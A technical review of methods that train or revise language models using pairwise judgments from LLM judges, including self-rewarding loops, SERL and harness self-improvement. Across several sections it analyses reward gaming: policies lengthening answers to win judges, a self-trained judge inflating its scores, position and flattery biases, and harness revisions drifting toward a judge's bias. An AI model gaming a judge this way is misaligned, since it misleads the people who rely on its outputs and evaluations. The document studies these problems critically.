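Tan and colleagues tried using pivots to speed up judging. In one version, they compared each of eight continuations only with the original text, the pivot, which takes 8 comparisons instead of the 28 in a round robin among the continuations. Overall, performance got worse with pivots, and they leave open how to make judging faster without losing quality.

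### Separate pairs, with ties removed

Comparing each answer with only one other takes the fewest judge calls. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train small models to answer questions in character, for instance as the Chinese poet Li Bai. The policy writes eight responses, and a program randomly splits them into four pairs. The judge reads each pair in both orders, which takes eight calls, no more than scoring each response separately would take.

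If the judge prefers the same response in both orders, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one. A winner that is longer than the shortest winner in the group gets a smaller reward. If the two verdicts disagree, both responses are left out of the update. This filter reduces noise before GRPO can amplify it. It discards every pair from a judge that always picks the first answer, and about half of the pairs from a judge that chooses at random each time.

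The drawback is that an answer's reward depends on which answer it is paired with. If the four answers from the earlier example form the pairs A–B and C–D, C gets a positive reward and B a negative one, even though the judge prefers B to C. Random pairing evens this out over many prompts, but the signal for any one prompt is crude.

With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the full method scored 4.99 out of 5 for matching the character's style, against 4.88 for GRPO trained on separate scores. For knowledge of the character, it scored 4.93 against 4.79. Cao and colleagues do not name the judge that supplied the training rewards.

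The full method also rewards variety, since training on preferences tends to make a policy's answers more alike. Before training, the eight responses to a prompt fell into 3.28 clusters of meaning on average. After ordinary GRPO, there were only 1.98. To counter this, a separate model converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and a program measures the distance *d*ᵢ between that vector and the average for its subgroup. The diversity reward is:

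*R*ᵢ(diversity) = (*d*ᵢ − min *d*) / (max *d* − min *d*)

The most typical response gets a diversity reward of 0 and the most unusual gets 1. If the distances in a subgroup hardly differ, every response gets 0, to avoid rewarding trivial variations. The total reward is the preference reward plus λ times the diversity reward, with λ between 0 and 1 in the experiments.

| Training on the 3-billion-parameter policy | Style | General answer quality | Clusters |
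|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, no diversity reward (GRPO) | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Verdicts, no diversity reward | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Verdicts and diversity reward | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Separate scores and diversity reward | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

The diversity reward increased the number of clusters from 1.84 to 2.27 but lowered general answer quality from 2.81 to 2.60. Every trained version scored below the original model's 3.11 on general quality.

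Cao and colleagues conclude from the last row that verdicts are critical, because style got much worse when scores replaced them. The first two rows are a fairer test of verdicts against scores because neither includes the diversity reward, and there verdicts improve style by only 0.09. The large drop in the last row may have come from combining scores with the diversity reward. When a judge gives nearly equal scores, the diversity reward accounts for most of the difference in reward between responses, and normalisation then enlarges that difference, so the policy learns to give unusual answers whether or not they are good.

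### Using only the ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the size of the rewards altogether. They rank the answers in a group and space the advantages evenly from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

*A*ᵢ = 2 − (rankᵢ − 1) · 4/(*G* − 1)

Their rewards come from outside reward models that score each answer separately, so eight answers need eight scorings and no comparisons. The argument for ranks is that such models are trained on pairwise preferences, so they are better at identifying which answer is preferable than at estimating how much better it is.

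Ranking changes very little for a consistent round robin, because win rates already leave out the margins of victory. The four answers in the first example would get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, which are the GRPO advantages multiplied by about 1.5. Ranking makes more difference to pointwise scores, where it stops one extreme score from dominating the group. But it also turns a negligible difference in score into a full step in rank, so it doesn't help when the order is noise.

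In Choi and colleagues' tests on summarising and chat, GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and GPT-5 as the evaluator, GOPO's outputs beat GRPO's from the same training step in 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat.

Some of that speed may come from larger updates. GRPO's squared advantages average 1, and GOPO's average 4(*G* + 1)/(3(*G* − 1)), or about 1.7 for eight answers. Choi and colleagues derive this difference and link it to GOPO's faster learning. Larger advantages also outweigh the KL penalty more easily, and GOPO's policies did move away from their starting point faster. For eight answers, multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.3 would give them the same mean square as GOPO's, and comparing the two methods after that change would show how much of the gain comes from the ranks.

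## Models trained on their own verdicts

Most of the policies described so far learned from an outside judge that stayed the same throughout training. When a policy judges its own outputs, the same weights produce both the outputs and the judgments, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. The judgments may improve along with the outputs, but they may also get worse, and then the next round of training data will be worse too.

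### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues wanted a judge that could improve during training. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A fine-tuned Llama model wrote the judgments, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as human annotators. The model therefore started with some human preference data but received no more later.

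In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times to choose a pair for DPO. It learned from its own scores twice, first on 3,964 pairs and then on 6,942. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations because they include the initial fine-tuning as the first.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4, as judge, compared the model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate was 9.9% after fine-tuning, 15.4% after the first DPO round and 20.4% after the second. Its answers also became more than twice as long, and these win rates don't correct for length. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred the trained model to a baseline more often after each round.

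The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of answer pairs to 80.4% and then 81.7% as the loop ran, which suggests that the loop was not damaging the judge. The initial examples of judging made a much bigger difference, since a model fine-tuned without them agreed on only 65.1%. However, the test used answers written by people, while during training the model judged its own.

The loop was not completely closed, because Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints on 253 prompts to decide when to stop each DPO run.

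### When the model's rankings are poor

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran a similar loop on smaller Llama models, with about 7 billion parameters, and tested them on five sets of questions with known answers. Models of this size are poor at writing judgments, so the loop ranks answers by a different measure of the model's preference:

*r*(*y*) = log π(*y*) − log π_ref(*y*)

This is how much more probable the answer *y* has become since the start of training. DPO uses the same quantity, multiplied by a constant β, in place of a latent quality. In each round, the model ranks five of its own answers and trains on the best and worst. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Before the first round, it was 49.4 for Llama 2 and 80.2 for Llama 3.

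| Source of the rankings | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 48.0 | 40.1 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| The model itself, with CREAM | 48.8 | 50.5 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| An outside reward model, helped by the correct answers | 58.9 | 59.4 | 83.1 | 82.1 |

Llama 2 lost nine points when trained on its own rankings but gained ten when trained on better ones, so the main problem was the rankings, not the training method.

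The explanation in *CREAM* is that DPO demands a winner even when two answers are equally good. The model learns the arbitrary preference as if it were real, and its next rankings build on the mistake. To limit this, CREAM has the current model and its previous version rank the same answers. It then calculates *C*, the share of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the versions agree on eight of them, *C* is 0.8 for that prompt. Training then uses each DPO pair in both directions:

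loss = *C* · L(preferred, rejected) + (1 − *C*) · L(rejected, preferred)

L is the DPO loss, with the answer to favour written first. When *C* is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When *C* is 0.5, the two terms balance, and training pushes the model towards having no preference between the answers. Because *C* is an average for the whole round, it weakens the learned preference on every pair, not only the doubtful ones.

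Without this correction, the Llama 3 versions before and after the first round agreed on just 39% of pairs, less than two random rankings would on average, and those before and after the next round agreed on 46%. With CREAM, agreement was 73% and then 92%. Consistent rankings can still be wrong, and even with CREAM the models matched known preferences on no more than 70% of answer pairs.

### When the answers become too similar

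A loop can also run out of useful differences, because a model's worst answers improve along with its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini score both answers and found that the gap between them shrank ninefold over four rounds. This weakens DPO because its gradient contains the term

∇log π(*y*⁺) − ∇log π(*y*⁻)

The first part makes the preferred answer more probable and the second makes the rejected one less probable. If the answers are nearly the same, the two parts nearly cancel.

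The proposed fix adds answers from an older and a newer version of the model, all scored by the current model. If an answer from the original model scores below the current model's worst, it replaces that one as the rejected answer. The method then trains a temporary model on the resulting pairs. If the temporary model's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the preferred answer.

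The repair raised Llama 3.1 8B's best win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4o, from 19.7% with the ordinary loop to 29.4%. Most of the improvement came from the older rejected answers, since the win rate still reached 29.1% without the temporary model. The repair made little difference for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose win rate was 33.7% with the repair and 32.9% with the ordinary loop.

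The same experiments compared self-judging with using an outside judge. The 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J, a model built for judging, did about as well as the policy, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), however, judging by a 34-billion-parameter reward model produced a worse policy after one round than self-judging did, perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers.

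### Judging the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* addresses another weakness of the original loop, which trains the model to write but not to judge. It adds a third role, the *meta-judge*, which compares two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. One model, initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays all three roles.

The model writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer out of 5, 11 times. The average scores determine the DPO pair that trains the writer. When several answers have similar scores, the method prefers the shortest of the good ones and rejects the longest of the bad ones, which keeps answers from getting longer. To train the judge, the method uses the answer whose scores varied most. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and the best and worst judgments form a second DPO pair.

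After four rounds, the model's AlpacaEval 2.0 length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length, had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%, so most of the gain came from training the model to write answers.

The judge itself improved little. On 170 pairs of answers from the original model, it agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% at the end, compared with 50% for random guessing. A weak judge can still provide a useful signal if training uses only the answers it ranks best and worst. When the final judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the order 64.5% of the time.

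Judge training also inflated scores. In the first round, when two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 63% of the time. By the second round, it did so 98% of the time. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The last two rounds trained only the writer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests comparing answers directly as a possible way to avoid score inflation.

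### SERL: rewarding answers and verdicts together

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces scores with comparisons and trains one model, Qwen3-8B, to answer prompts and judge answers at the same time. The model writes four answers to each prompt, then compares each of the six possible pairs four times, with the order of the answers swapped in half of the comparisons. The 24 verdicts are used to compute a reward for each answer and each verdict, and GRPO updates the model using both kinds of reward.

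The reward for an answer is based on its wins:

*R*_A(*i*) = (1/24) · Σ β, summed over the verdicts that answer *i* wins

If β were always 1, this would be half the answer's win rate, because each answer takes part in 12 of the 24 verdicts. The factor of one half has no effect once GRPO normalises the rewards.

The weight β controls length. It equals the loser's length divided by the winner's, so a win by a shorter answer counts for more. A win doesn't count if the winner's length differs from the loser's by 20% or more. Summaries stayed at around 600 tokens with this control, but grew to over 1,000 within a few training iterations without it. As written, the formula also discourages unusually short answers, because their wins over much longer ones don't count.

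The reward for a verdict depends on whether it agrees with the overall ranking:

*R*_J = sign( *R*_A(winner) − *R*_A(loser) )

A verdict earns +1 if its winner has the higher reward overall, −1 if its winner has the lower one, and 0 if the two rewards are equal. Suppose the judge compares A and B four times, preferring A three times and B once, and A has the higher reward overall. The three verdicts for A each earn +1, and the verdict for B earns −1.

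This trains the judge to be consistent but doesn't test whether its verdicts are correct. A judge that always preferred the more flattering answer would produce a perfectly coherent ranking and earn +1 every time. The average judge reward rose to 0.6, which Ou and colleagues interpreted as 80% accuracy in terms of consistency. Leaving ties aside, this means that 80% of verdicts agreed with the ranking derived from those same verdicts.

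Swapping the order of the answers keeps the judge from being rewarded for consistently favouring one position. If the judge always chose whichever answer came first and the order never changed, the first answer would beat all the others, the second would beat the third and fourth, and so on. The judge would earn the full reward without reading the answers. With swapping, every answer would win half of its comparisons, so, apart from the small effect of the length weights, there would be no ranking and no reward. In the experiment without swapping, the judge did come to favour whichever answer came second.

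The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Version | Length-controlled | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.37 | 55.07 |
| SERL | 59.90 | 69.88 |
| SERL without the verdict reward | 54.50 | 65.47 |
| SERL without the answer reward | 51.47 | 54.95 |
| SERL without order swapping | 54.01 | 63.33 |

Without the verdict reward, most of the length-controlled gain disappears, although most of the uncorrected gain remains. If the model had only been learning to agree with itself, its answers should not have improved. Its win rate fell slightly when it trained without the answer reward, using only the consistency of its verdicts.

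Ou and colleagues also trained the same model with a simpler method, in which it wrote two answers, picked the better one using the same judge prompt, and learned from the pair through DPO. This raised the length-controlled win rate to only 54.07%. On story writing, though, the two methods were almost equal. When GPT-4o compared their stories on 300 prompts, SERL won 31, lost 28 and tied 241. Against the untrained model, SERL won 78, lost 9 and tied 213.

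SERL's evaluations closely resemble its training. For general questions, the judge prompt used in training is adapted from AlpacaEval's. In the published examples for summaries and stories, GPT-4o applies the same criteria that the policy used when judging itself. SERL therefore improved the policy's outputs on these criteria as judged by a different model, not just by the policy itself. The results don't show whether readers with other priorities would notice an improvement.

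### Kimi K2: practising on checkable tasks

SERL can check its judge's verdicts only against one another, but Moonshot AI gave Kimi K2 an outside check on its judging. Three kinds of rubric apply to Kimi K2's open-ended answers. Core rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity and objectivity. Prescriptive rubrics forbid tricks for winning approval, such as opening with praise for the user. Human-written rubrics cover particular kinds of request.

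Moonshot keeps updating K2's judging on tasks with verifiable rewards, hoping the skill will carry over to essays and advice. The updates also keep the judge current as the policy's answers change.

Moonshot's 2025 technical report on K2 gives results for the finished model, which also learned from many other kinds of data and reward, but not for a version trained without self-ranking. K2 therefore shows that the method is practical in a large model, but not how much it contributes. The report also doesn't test whether judging skill transfers from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. It warns that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous.

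For Kimi K2.5, released in 2026, Moonshot extended the approach to what it calls generative reward models, language models that evaluate an output in writing. It used them for coding and search agents as well as chat, with several alternative rubrics for different tasks. The term could refer to either the policy judging itself or a separate judge.

### Behavioral Self-Rewarding: comparing only what the tests can't separate

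*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* gives the policy's verdicts a much smaller role. Its method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, uses them only to distinguish between bug-fix attempts that had the same test result. In the main experiments, the policy compares only failed attempts.

The policy makes eight attempts at each task, with up to 40 steps per attempt. To judge two failures, it reads the bug report, the reference solution and a shortened log of each attempt, with the actions and their results but not the policy's private reasoning. It is prompted to choose the attempt that made more progress towards the real bug, ignoring verbosity, confidence and style, and to rate its preference as slight, clear or strong. When all eight attempts fail, it makes about 20 of the 28 possible comparisons, mostly between attempts with similar win-loss records so far.

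A program fits Bradley–Terry qualities to these verdicts, giving more weight to stronger preferences, and then standardises them. Attempts within half a standard deviation of the average get no extra reward, because the differences there may be noise. For the others, the program rescales the qualities to a number *q* between −1 and 1. The final rewards are:

*R* = 0.15 · *q* for a failed attempt, and *R* = 1 for a successful one

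A failure can't get more than 0.15, however highly the judge rates it. More generally, if the largest adjustments to failures and successes add up to less than 1, every success will outrank every failure.

The training algorithm also keeps these rewards small. GRPO would turn them into a full-sized update. The experiments instead use a variant that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

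*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(rewards of the other attempts)

When all eight attempts fail, the extra rewards add up to zero, so the largest possible advantage is 0.15 × 8/7, or about 0.17. A single success among seven failures gets an advantage of 1. The judge's opinion therefore has at most about one-sixth of the influence of a passed test, but it lets the policy learn even when every attempt fails, which the tests alone would not.

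The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks built from real software projects. Each figure is an average of three evaluation runs.

| Policy and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | SWE-bench Verified, with verdicts | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | SWE-bench-Live Lite, with verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
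| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The gains are small, but they appear in every row and on a third benchmark, which tests command-line tasks. For the larger policy, the gain on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.7 points across evaluation runs. That standard deviation doesn't include variation between training runs, each of which took six to eight days.

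Extra variation in the rewards doesn't by itself explain the gain from verdicts. With random rewards of the same size instead, the 14-billion-parameter policy solved 30.9% of problems, about the same as with tests alone. Longer training doesn't explain the gain either. Judging added about 20% to the training time, but the policy trained with verdicts did better after 270 steps than the policy trained without them did after 400.

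Comparing successes as well as failures brought no further improvement. In preliminary trials, the researchers replaced pairwise comparison with either ranking the whole group at once or grading each attempt separately against a rubric. Neither alternative brought further improvement, though the researchers didn't tune them.

In every experiment, the judge's prompt includes the reference solution. The verdicts may be useful mainly because the judge can see what a correct fix looks like. If so, the method would work less well for essays or advice, which have no such solution. Even with this help, the judge became somewhat less reliable over time. Every ten training steps, Kimi K2.5 judged 200 of the pairs that the policy judged. Agreement between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 but declined late in training.

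### Which gains depend on LLM judges

The headline gains of the original self-rewarding loop, Meta-Rewarding, Temporal Self-Rewarding and SERL were measured using GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the judge. For SERL's summaries, Ou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts against GPT-4 Turbo's and found similar results, but both are OpenAI models and may share preferences. Only Yuan and colleagues also had people directly compare the trained models' answers, on 50 prompts.

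The original loop did less well on tests with answer keys. While Llama 2 70B's win rate doubled, its accuracy fell on four of the five benchmarks in the main results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and on the harder questions in ARC, a science test, from 57.5% to 53.1%. It stayed at about 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The training prompts had little to do with these subjects, so the model's open-ended answers may still have improved, as GPT-4 judged. But the results show that a model can improve greatly according to GPT-4 while losing accuracy elsewhere.

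Temporal Self-Rewarding did better on this kind of test. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 53.0% to 56.3%, while the ordinary loop raised it to 55.0%. It also raised the share of HumanEval programming problems the model solved from 22.0% to 26.2%, while the ordinary loop raised it to 23.8%.

The main results for CREAM and Behavioral Self-Rewarding come from answer keys and software tests, not from an LLM judge. Both methods improved by about one to three percentage points over the same model before the loop, or over training with tests alone.

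## Revising an agent's instructions by comparing successive outputs

People who use a closed model such as Claude can't update its weights, but they can change the harness around it. A judgment about which of two outputs is better can also guide those changes. Because the weights stay fixed, everything the system learns has to be stored in the harness.

### Recursive Harness Self-Improvement

Lee and colleagues, at Sakana AI and UC Berkeley, published Recursive Harness Self-Improvement (RHI) in July 2026. It develops a separate harness for each task. The harness is a block of text in the prompt that describes a team of agents, including the information each must hand over and the order in which a lead agent calls on the others. The method repeats five steps:

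1. The agent carries out the task with the current harness.
2. A judge model compares the new output with the previous one and returns a win, a loss or a tie.
3. A program adds the verdict to the history for that task.
4. The program calculates the share of tasks on which the new output won. If that share is below a chosen threshold, the process stops.
5. Another language model, the harness optimiser, reads the current harness and the history and writes a new harness.

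Each round requires one agent run and one comparison per task, because the previous output is already saved. A method that compared every pair in a population of eight harnesses would need eight runs and 28 comparisons per task.

As written, the algorithm has no step for reverting to an earlier harness. The optimiser always revises the latest one, even if that harness's output has just lost a comparison, and has to work out from the history what to undo.

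The paper formally describes the history as containing only verdicts, but the prompts in its appendix show that the optimiser also receives the judge's written reasons, a list of recurring faults and excerpts from the agent's files. In one example, from a finance task, both submissions pointed to the same folder, so the judge apparently compared an output with itself. It declared a tie, which gave the optimiser no guidance on how to improve, but in its written reasons it identified two faults. The report called a result statistically significant although its p-value was 0.122, and the report and the metrics file named different models as the main one.

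The optimiser turns such criticisms into rules. For a task on predicting angles in protein structures, the initial harness listed ten general drug-discovery roles. A later version had a workflow of 24 numbered steps, in which one agent checked the report's claims against the result files and another looked for leftover placeholder code. These rules address real faults, but mostly faults that a judge can find by reading files.

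### Why beating the previous version might be enough

A user wants a harness that does well against alternatives in general, not just against its predecessor. Lee and colleagues argue that a harness that improves on its predecessor also improves against alternatives in general. In their looser version of the Bradley–Terry model, a harness *H* has a latent quality *u*(*H*), and its chance of beating another harness rises with the difference between their qualities. The win rate of *H* against a fixed population is the average of its chances against each rival, and raising *u*(*H*) raises all of them. If a new harness has more than an even chance of beating its predecessor, its *u* must be higher, so its win rate against the population must be higher too.

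RHI has only one verdict, on one output from each harness, as evidence of that chance. A revision that makes the harness slightly worse could still win 45% of the time. Lee and colleagues describe the process as noisy and rely on the accumulated history to make it more reliable. But each verdict in the history concerns a different pair of versions, so the method never repeats a comparison to check it.

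The argument also needs the win probability to depend only on the difference in a single latent quality. Suppose instead that the judge picks whichever output is better on at least two of three criteria, and that four successive versions have these qualities:

| Version | Accuracy | Reproducibility | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 2 |

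B beats A on reproducibility and presentation, C beats B on accuracy and presentation, and D beats C on accuracy and reproducibility. Each revision wins its comparison, but D is worse than A on all three criteria. No set of latent qualities can account for this judge's choices, because the three wins imply that *u*(D) is greater than *u*(A), while the judge would choose A over D. Comparing D with A would reveal the problem, but RHI only compares neighbouring versions.

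A bias towards a surface feature causes a different failure. Suppose the judge's *u* is a report's real quality plus a bonus for length. Each revision lowers real quality by 0.2 but adds enough text to earn a bonus of 0.5. Each version then beats the one before it 57% of the time on the Bradley–Terry curve. After four revisions, real quality has fallen by 0.8 and *u* has risen by 1.2, so the latest version beats the original in 77% of comparisons. The mathematics holds at every step, but *u* is not what the user cares about, so comparing the latest version with the original would not reveal the decline. The bonus would cancel out if all the reports were equally long, so a constant bias does harm only when revisions change the feature it rewards.

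### What the experiment found

Lee and colleagues had a language model turn three job advertisements (in quantitative finance, robotics and pharmaceutical research) into 30 machine-learning research tasks. One task is to test whether Wikipedia page views help predict share prices. Each output is a complete code repository with a report, plots and a file of metrics.

The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort. The baselines were the same models without the harness, at settings that use more computation. "Ultracode", one of the settings for Opus 4.8, also has a built-in workflow that can create subagents. In most comparisons, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model each judged every pair three times. The comparisons for Opus 4.7 used six judge configurations.

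The agent with the revised harness did better in every row of the table below. Costs are multiples of what the same model costs at high effort without a harness.

| Model | Revisions to the harness | Rival setting | Cost with harness | Cost of rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | Maximum effort | 2.38 | 2.56 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | Maximum effort | 2.11 | 2.60 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | Maximum effort | 1.69 | 2.19 |
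| Opus 4.8 | 2 | Ultracode | 1.69 | 4.15 |

Sonnet 4.6 won on 20 of the 30 tasks. If the two settings were equally good and ties were impossible, chance would give at least 20 wins about 5% of the time. Judging the same outputs repeatedly doesn't add any tasks, so this result is only suggestive by itself. The improvement in all three models is more convincing.

The revisions improved on the initial harness. With the initial harness, Opus 4.7 lost to both of its higher-effort settings, but after one revision it beat both. Longer outputs don't seem to explain the improvement, at least for Sonnet, which used between 1.71 and 1.86 times the baseline number of output tokens in every round. But Lee and colleagues report no run in which the optimiser rewrote the harness without seeing any verdicts, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the comparisons and how much from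 the written criticism and the file excerpts.

Sonnet's gains from better instructions levelled off after two to four revisions and did not consistently close the gap to Opus 4.7, the stronger model.

The largest saving, about 60% for Opus 4.8 against ultracode, appears to count only a single run with the finished harness. Producing that harness, the second revision, also takes one run with the initial harness and one with the first revision. If those cost about as much as the final run, the total is about 5, compared with 4.15 for one ultracode run, excluding the cost of the judge and the optimiser. Since the harness is specific to one task, the user saves money only by repeating that task or one much like it.

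Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the resources spent on search can cancel the gains. They cite *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), which found that under a fixed budget, automatic harness revision did not consistently beat simpler methods such as running several attempts in parallel. They respond that each round of RHI uses few resources, but they don't report a test in which the competing methods had the same total budget. The search may be easier to justify for their longer-term aim of producing good records of agents at work for training future models. They leave that training to later research.

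### How far the final test is independent

The same judging protocol produced both the feedback and the final results, using six criteria: coverage of the required files, empirical rigour, reproducibility, presentation, engineering quality and relevance to the task. The optimiser never receives the judge's prompt, but it does receive the reasons the judge wrote while applying these criteria. In the published example, the feedback came from GPT-5.5, which was also one of the final judges.

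The protocol description doesn't mention swapping the answer order or having humans check the verdicts. The sample prompt also labels each submission with the type of run that produced it, such as "base" or "defaultTeam", so the comparison isn't blind. The judge sees text from the repositories but never runs the code, and in the sample it doesn't see the plots.

The results therefore show that an agent can use a judge's criticism to win more approval under the same criteria, partly from the same judge. The Claude judge provides some independence from GPT-5.5. Showing that the repositories are more useful would require having engineers check them or running the code.

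### Verdicts with and without reasons

In *Feedback Descent*, an earlier method, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) tested how much of the benefit comes from the reasons. Their method also improves a text by repeated comparison, but it compares each new candidate with the best version so far. The criticism stays in the history either way, but the candidate replaces the best version only if it wins, so a losing revision cannot become the new starting point. This rule would not have helped in the example with versions A to D, because every new version beat the current best.

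One of their experiments used a language model to design molecules, written as strings of characters, that should bind to a given protein. The table shows average scores over six proteins, where higher is better.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Verdicts and reasons | 9.91 |
| Verdicts only | 8.17 |
| No feedback, keeping the best of many samples | 8.13 |
| Reasons shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

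Verdicts alone were hardly better than repeated sampling, even though here a scoring program, not an LLM judge, produced them. The model can learn from a win or a loss which version to keep, but not what to change.

The experiment probably overstates how much reasons would add to a judgment of an essay. The feedback included calculated chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds, which are facts from outside the model. Nearly half of the average gap between the full method and verdicts alone also came from one protein, on which the scores were 10.62 and 5.86. The full method was still ahead on all six proteins.

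For drawings, the comparisons did come from an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini. It compared each pair of images in both orders, and the method accepted a winner only if the two verdicts agreed. After five rounds, the revised drawings won at least half of their comparisons with directly prompted drawings for all 20 combinations of subject and style, even when the direct prompt included the judge's criteria.

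Revising prompts can also compete with training the model. When Feedback Descent optimised the prompts for Qwen3-8B on four tasks with checkable results, the model did better on all four than a version trained with GRPO on a matched budget. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, it scored 60.0, compared with 43.3 for the GRPO version.

### Testing the judge before using it

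If the judge is unreliable, its reasons may be no better than its verdicts. *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the general judge with a *verifier program* that can be tested and updated. The program scores an answer on several explicit criteria, mostly by asking a fixed language model, and combines the scores.

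To test a verifier, the method takes an existing answer and makes a copy with one thing wrong. The edit might remove required content, add an unsupported claim or insert irrelevant material. A good verifier should score the original clearly higher. The pairs form families according to the type of edit, and the method ranks verifiers by their *driving capacity*:

*C* = ¼ · min over families *j* of (2*p*ⱼ − 1)

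Here *p*ⱼ is the share of pairs in family *j* on which the verifier picks the original. Suppose one verifier is right on 95%, 95% and 50% of pairs in three families, and another is right on 75% in each. The first has the higher average accuracy, at 80%, but its driving capacity is 0 because it can only guess in one family. The method chooses the second, whose capacity is 0.125. A verifier that rewards padding should do badly on the family with irrelevant material, so this test can catch some biases that a comparison between successive outputs would miss, though not those that none of the families covers.

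On each task, the model writes a draft and the verifier identifies its weakest point. The model then makes one repair, and the user gets the repaired answer only if it scores higher than the draft by a set margin. An accepted repair can also become a general procedure that the harness stores for later tasks. The method periodically generates candidate verifiers, which have to beat the current one on the test pairs.

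A larger Qwen model compared revised and unrevised answers from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B on six sets of open-ended tasks. Each pair was presented in both orders, with no indication of which method produced which answer. Counting ties as half a win, answers revised with the full method won 59.0% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 57.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. When an ordinary LLM judge criticised and selected the answers instead, the figures fell to 48.0% and 46.9%, so the revised answers were slightly worse on average than the unrevised ones.

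The result for the 27-billion-parameter model is not fully independent, because the method found some of its criteria by comparing that model's answers with those of the stronger model that later judged the results. This overlap doesn't affect the smaller model, whose gain was slightly larger. On three sets of tasks with objective checks, the smaller model's average score rose from 36.1% to 38.5%.

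Most of this system's improvement came from criticizing and repairing the current answer. Updating its stored procedures, which are instructions learned from past tasks, added much less. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the full method won 58.3% of comparisons, compared with 56.7% without the updates and 50.8% without the repairs.

### Separating new faults from old ones

A single verdict on a new harness hides mixed effects, because a revision that fixes three things and breaks one can still be judged "better". *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the overall preference with a checklist. Before the agent starts a task, a language model reads the task and the descriptions of the available tools and writes yes-or-no checks. Afterwards, a program grades the checks it can test by running something, and the model grades the rest.

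The method then compares two successive versions of the harness on each check *c*:

priority(*c*) = max(0, pass rate before − pass rate now) + (1 − pass rate now)

With one result per version, a check that used to pass and now fails gets a priority of 2, one that failed both times gets 1, and one that passes now gets 0. The model that rewrites the harness receives a list with the newly broken checks at the top, along with instructions to protect the rules behind the passing checks.

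To be accepted, a new harness must also raise the average score by more than the average loss from tasks that got worse. Leaving aside a small allowance for noise, total gains must therefore be more than twice total losses. A revision that gains 35 points on some tasks and loses 20 on others raises the average, but the method rejects it. If only a few tasks got worse, the method may first try to rescue the revision by limiting the new rule to cases where a stated condition holds.

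Zhang and colleagues prove that this gate keeps the average score from falling on the tasks used for the decision. Because the system gives itself these scores, the guarantee does not rule out a steady drift towards whatever the reviewer wrongly accepts. The final results are some evidence against such a drift, because they come from the benchmarks' own evaluations, which the system never saw while revising its harness. Of the 19 revisions that passed the gate after the agent had rerun the tasks, 15 raised accuracy on held-out tasks and four left it unchanged.

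In the two main tests of this kind, the same model, Gemini 4, did the tasks, reviewed its own work and rewrote the harness. Drift Gauntlet presents streams of tasks that change without warning, for instance from querying databases to calling software tools. GUARD raised average accuracy from 69.9% to 73.2%. The next best method reached 72.4%, a difference of about three tasks out of 360. On a set of 43 calendar tasks from EvoHarnessBench, the score rose from 71.9% to 80.8%. That was the best of five configurations the researchers ran on the same test tasks, so it is probably a little too high. The five averaged 77.1%, and the lowest, at 75.6%, still beat every rival method.

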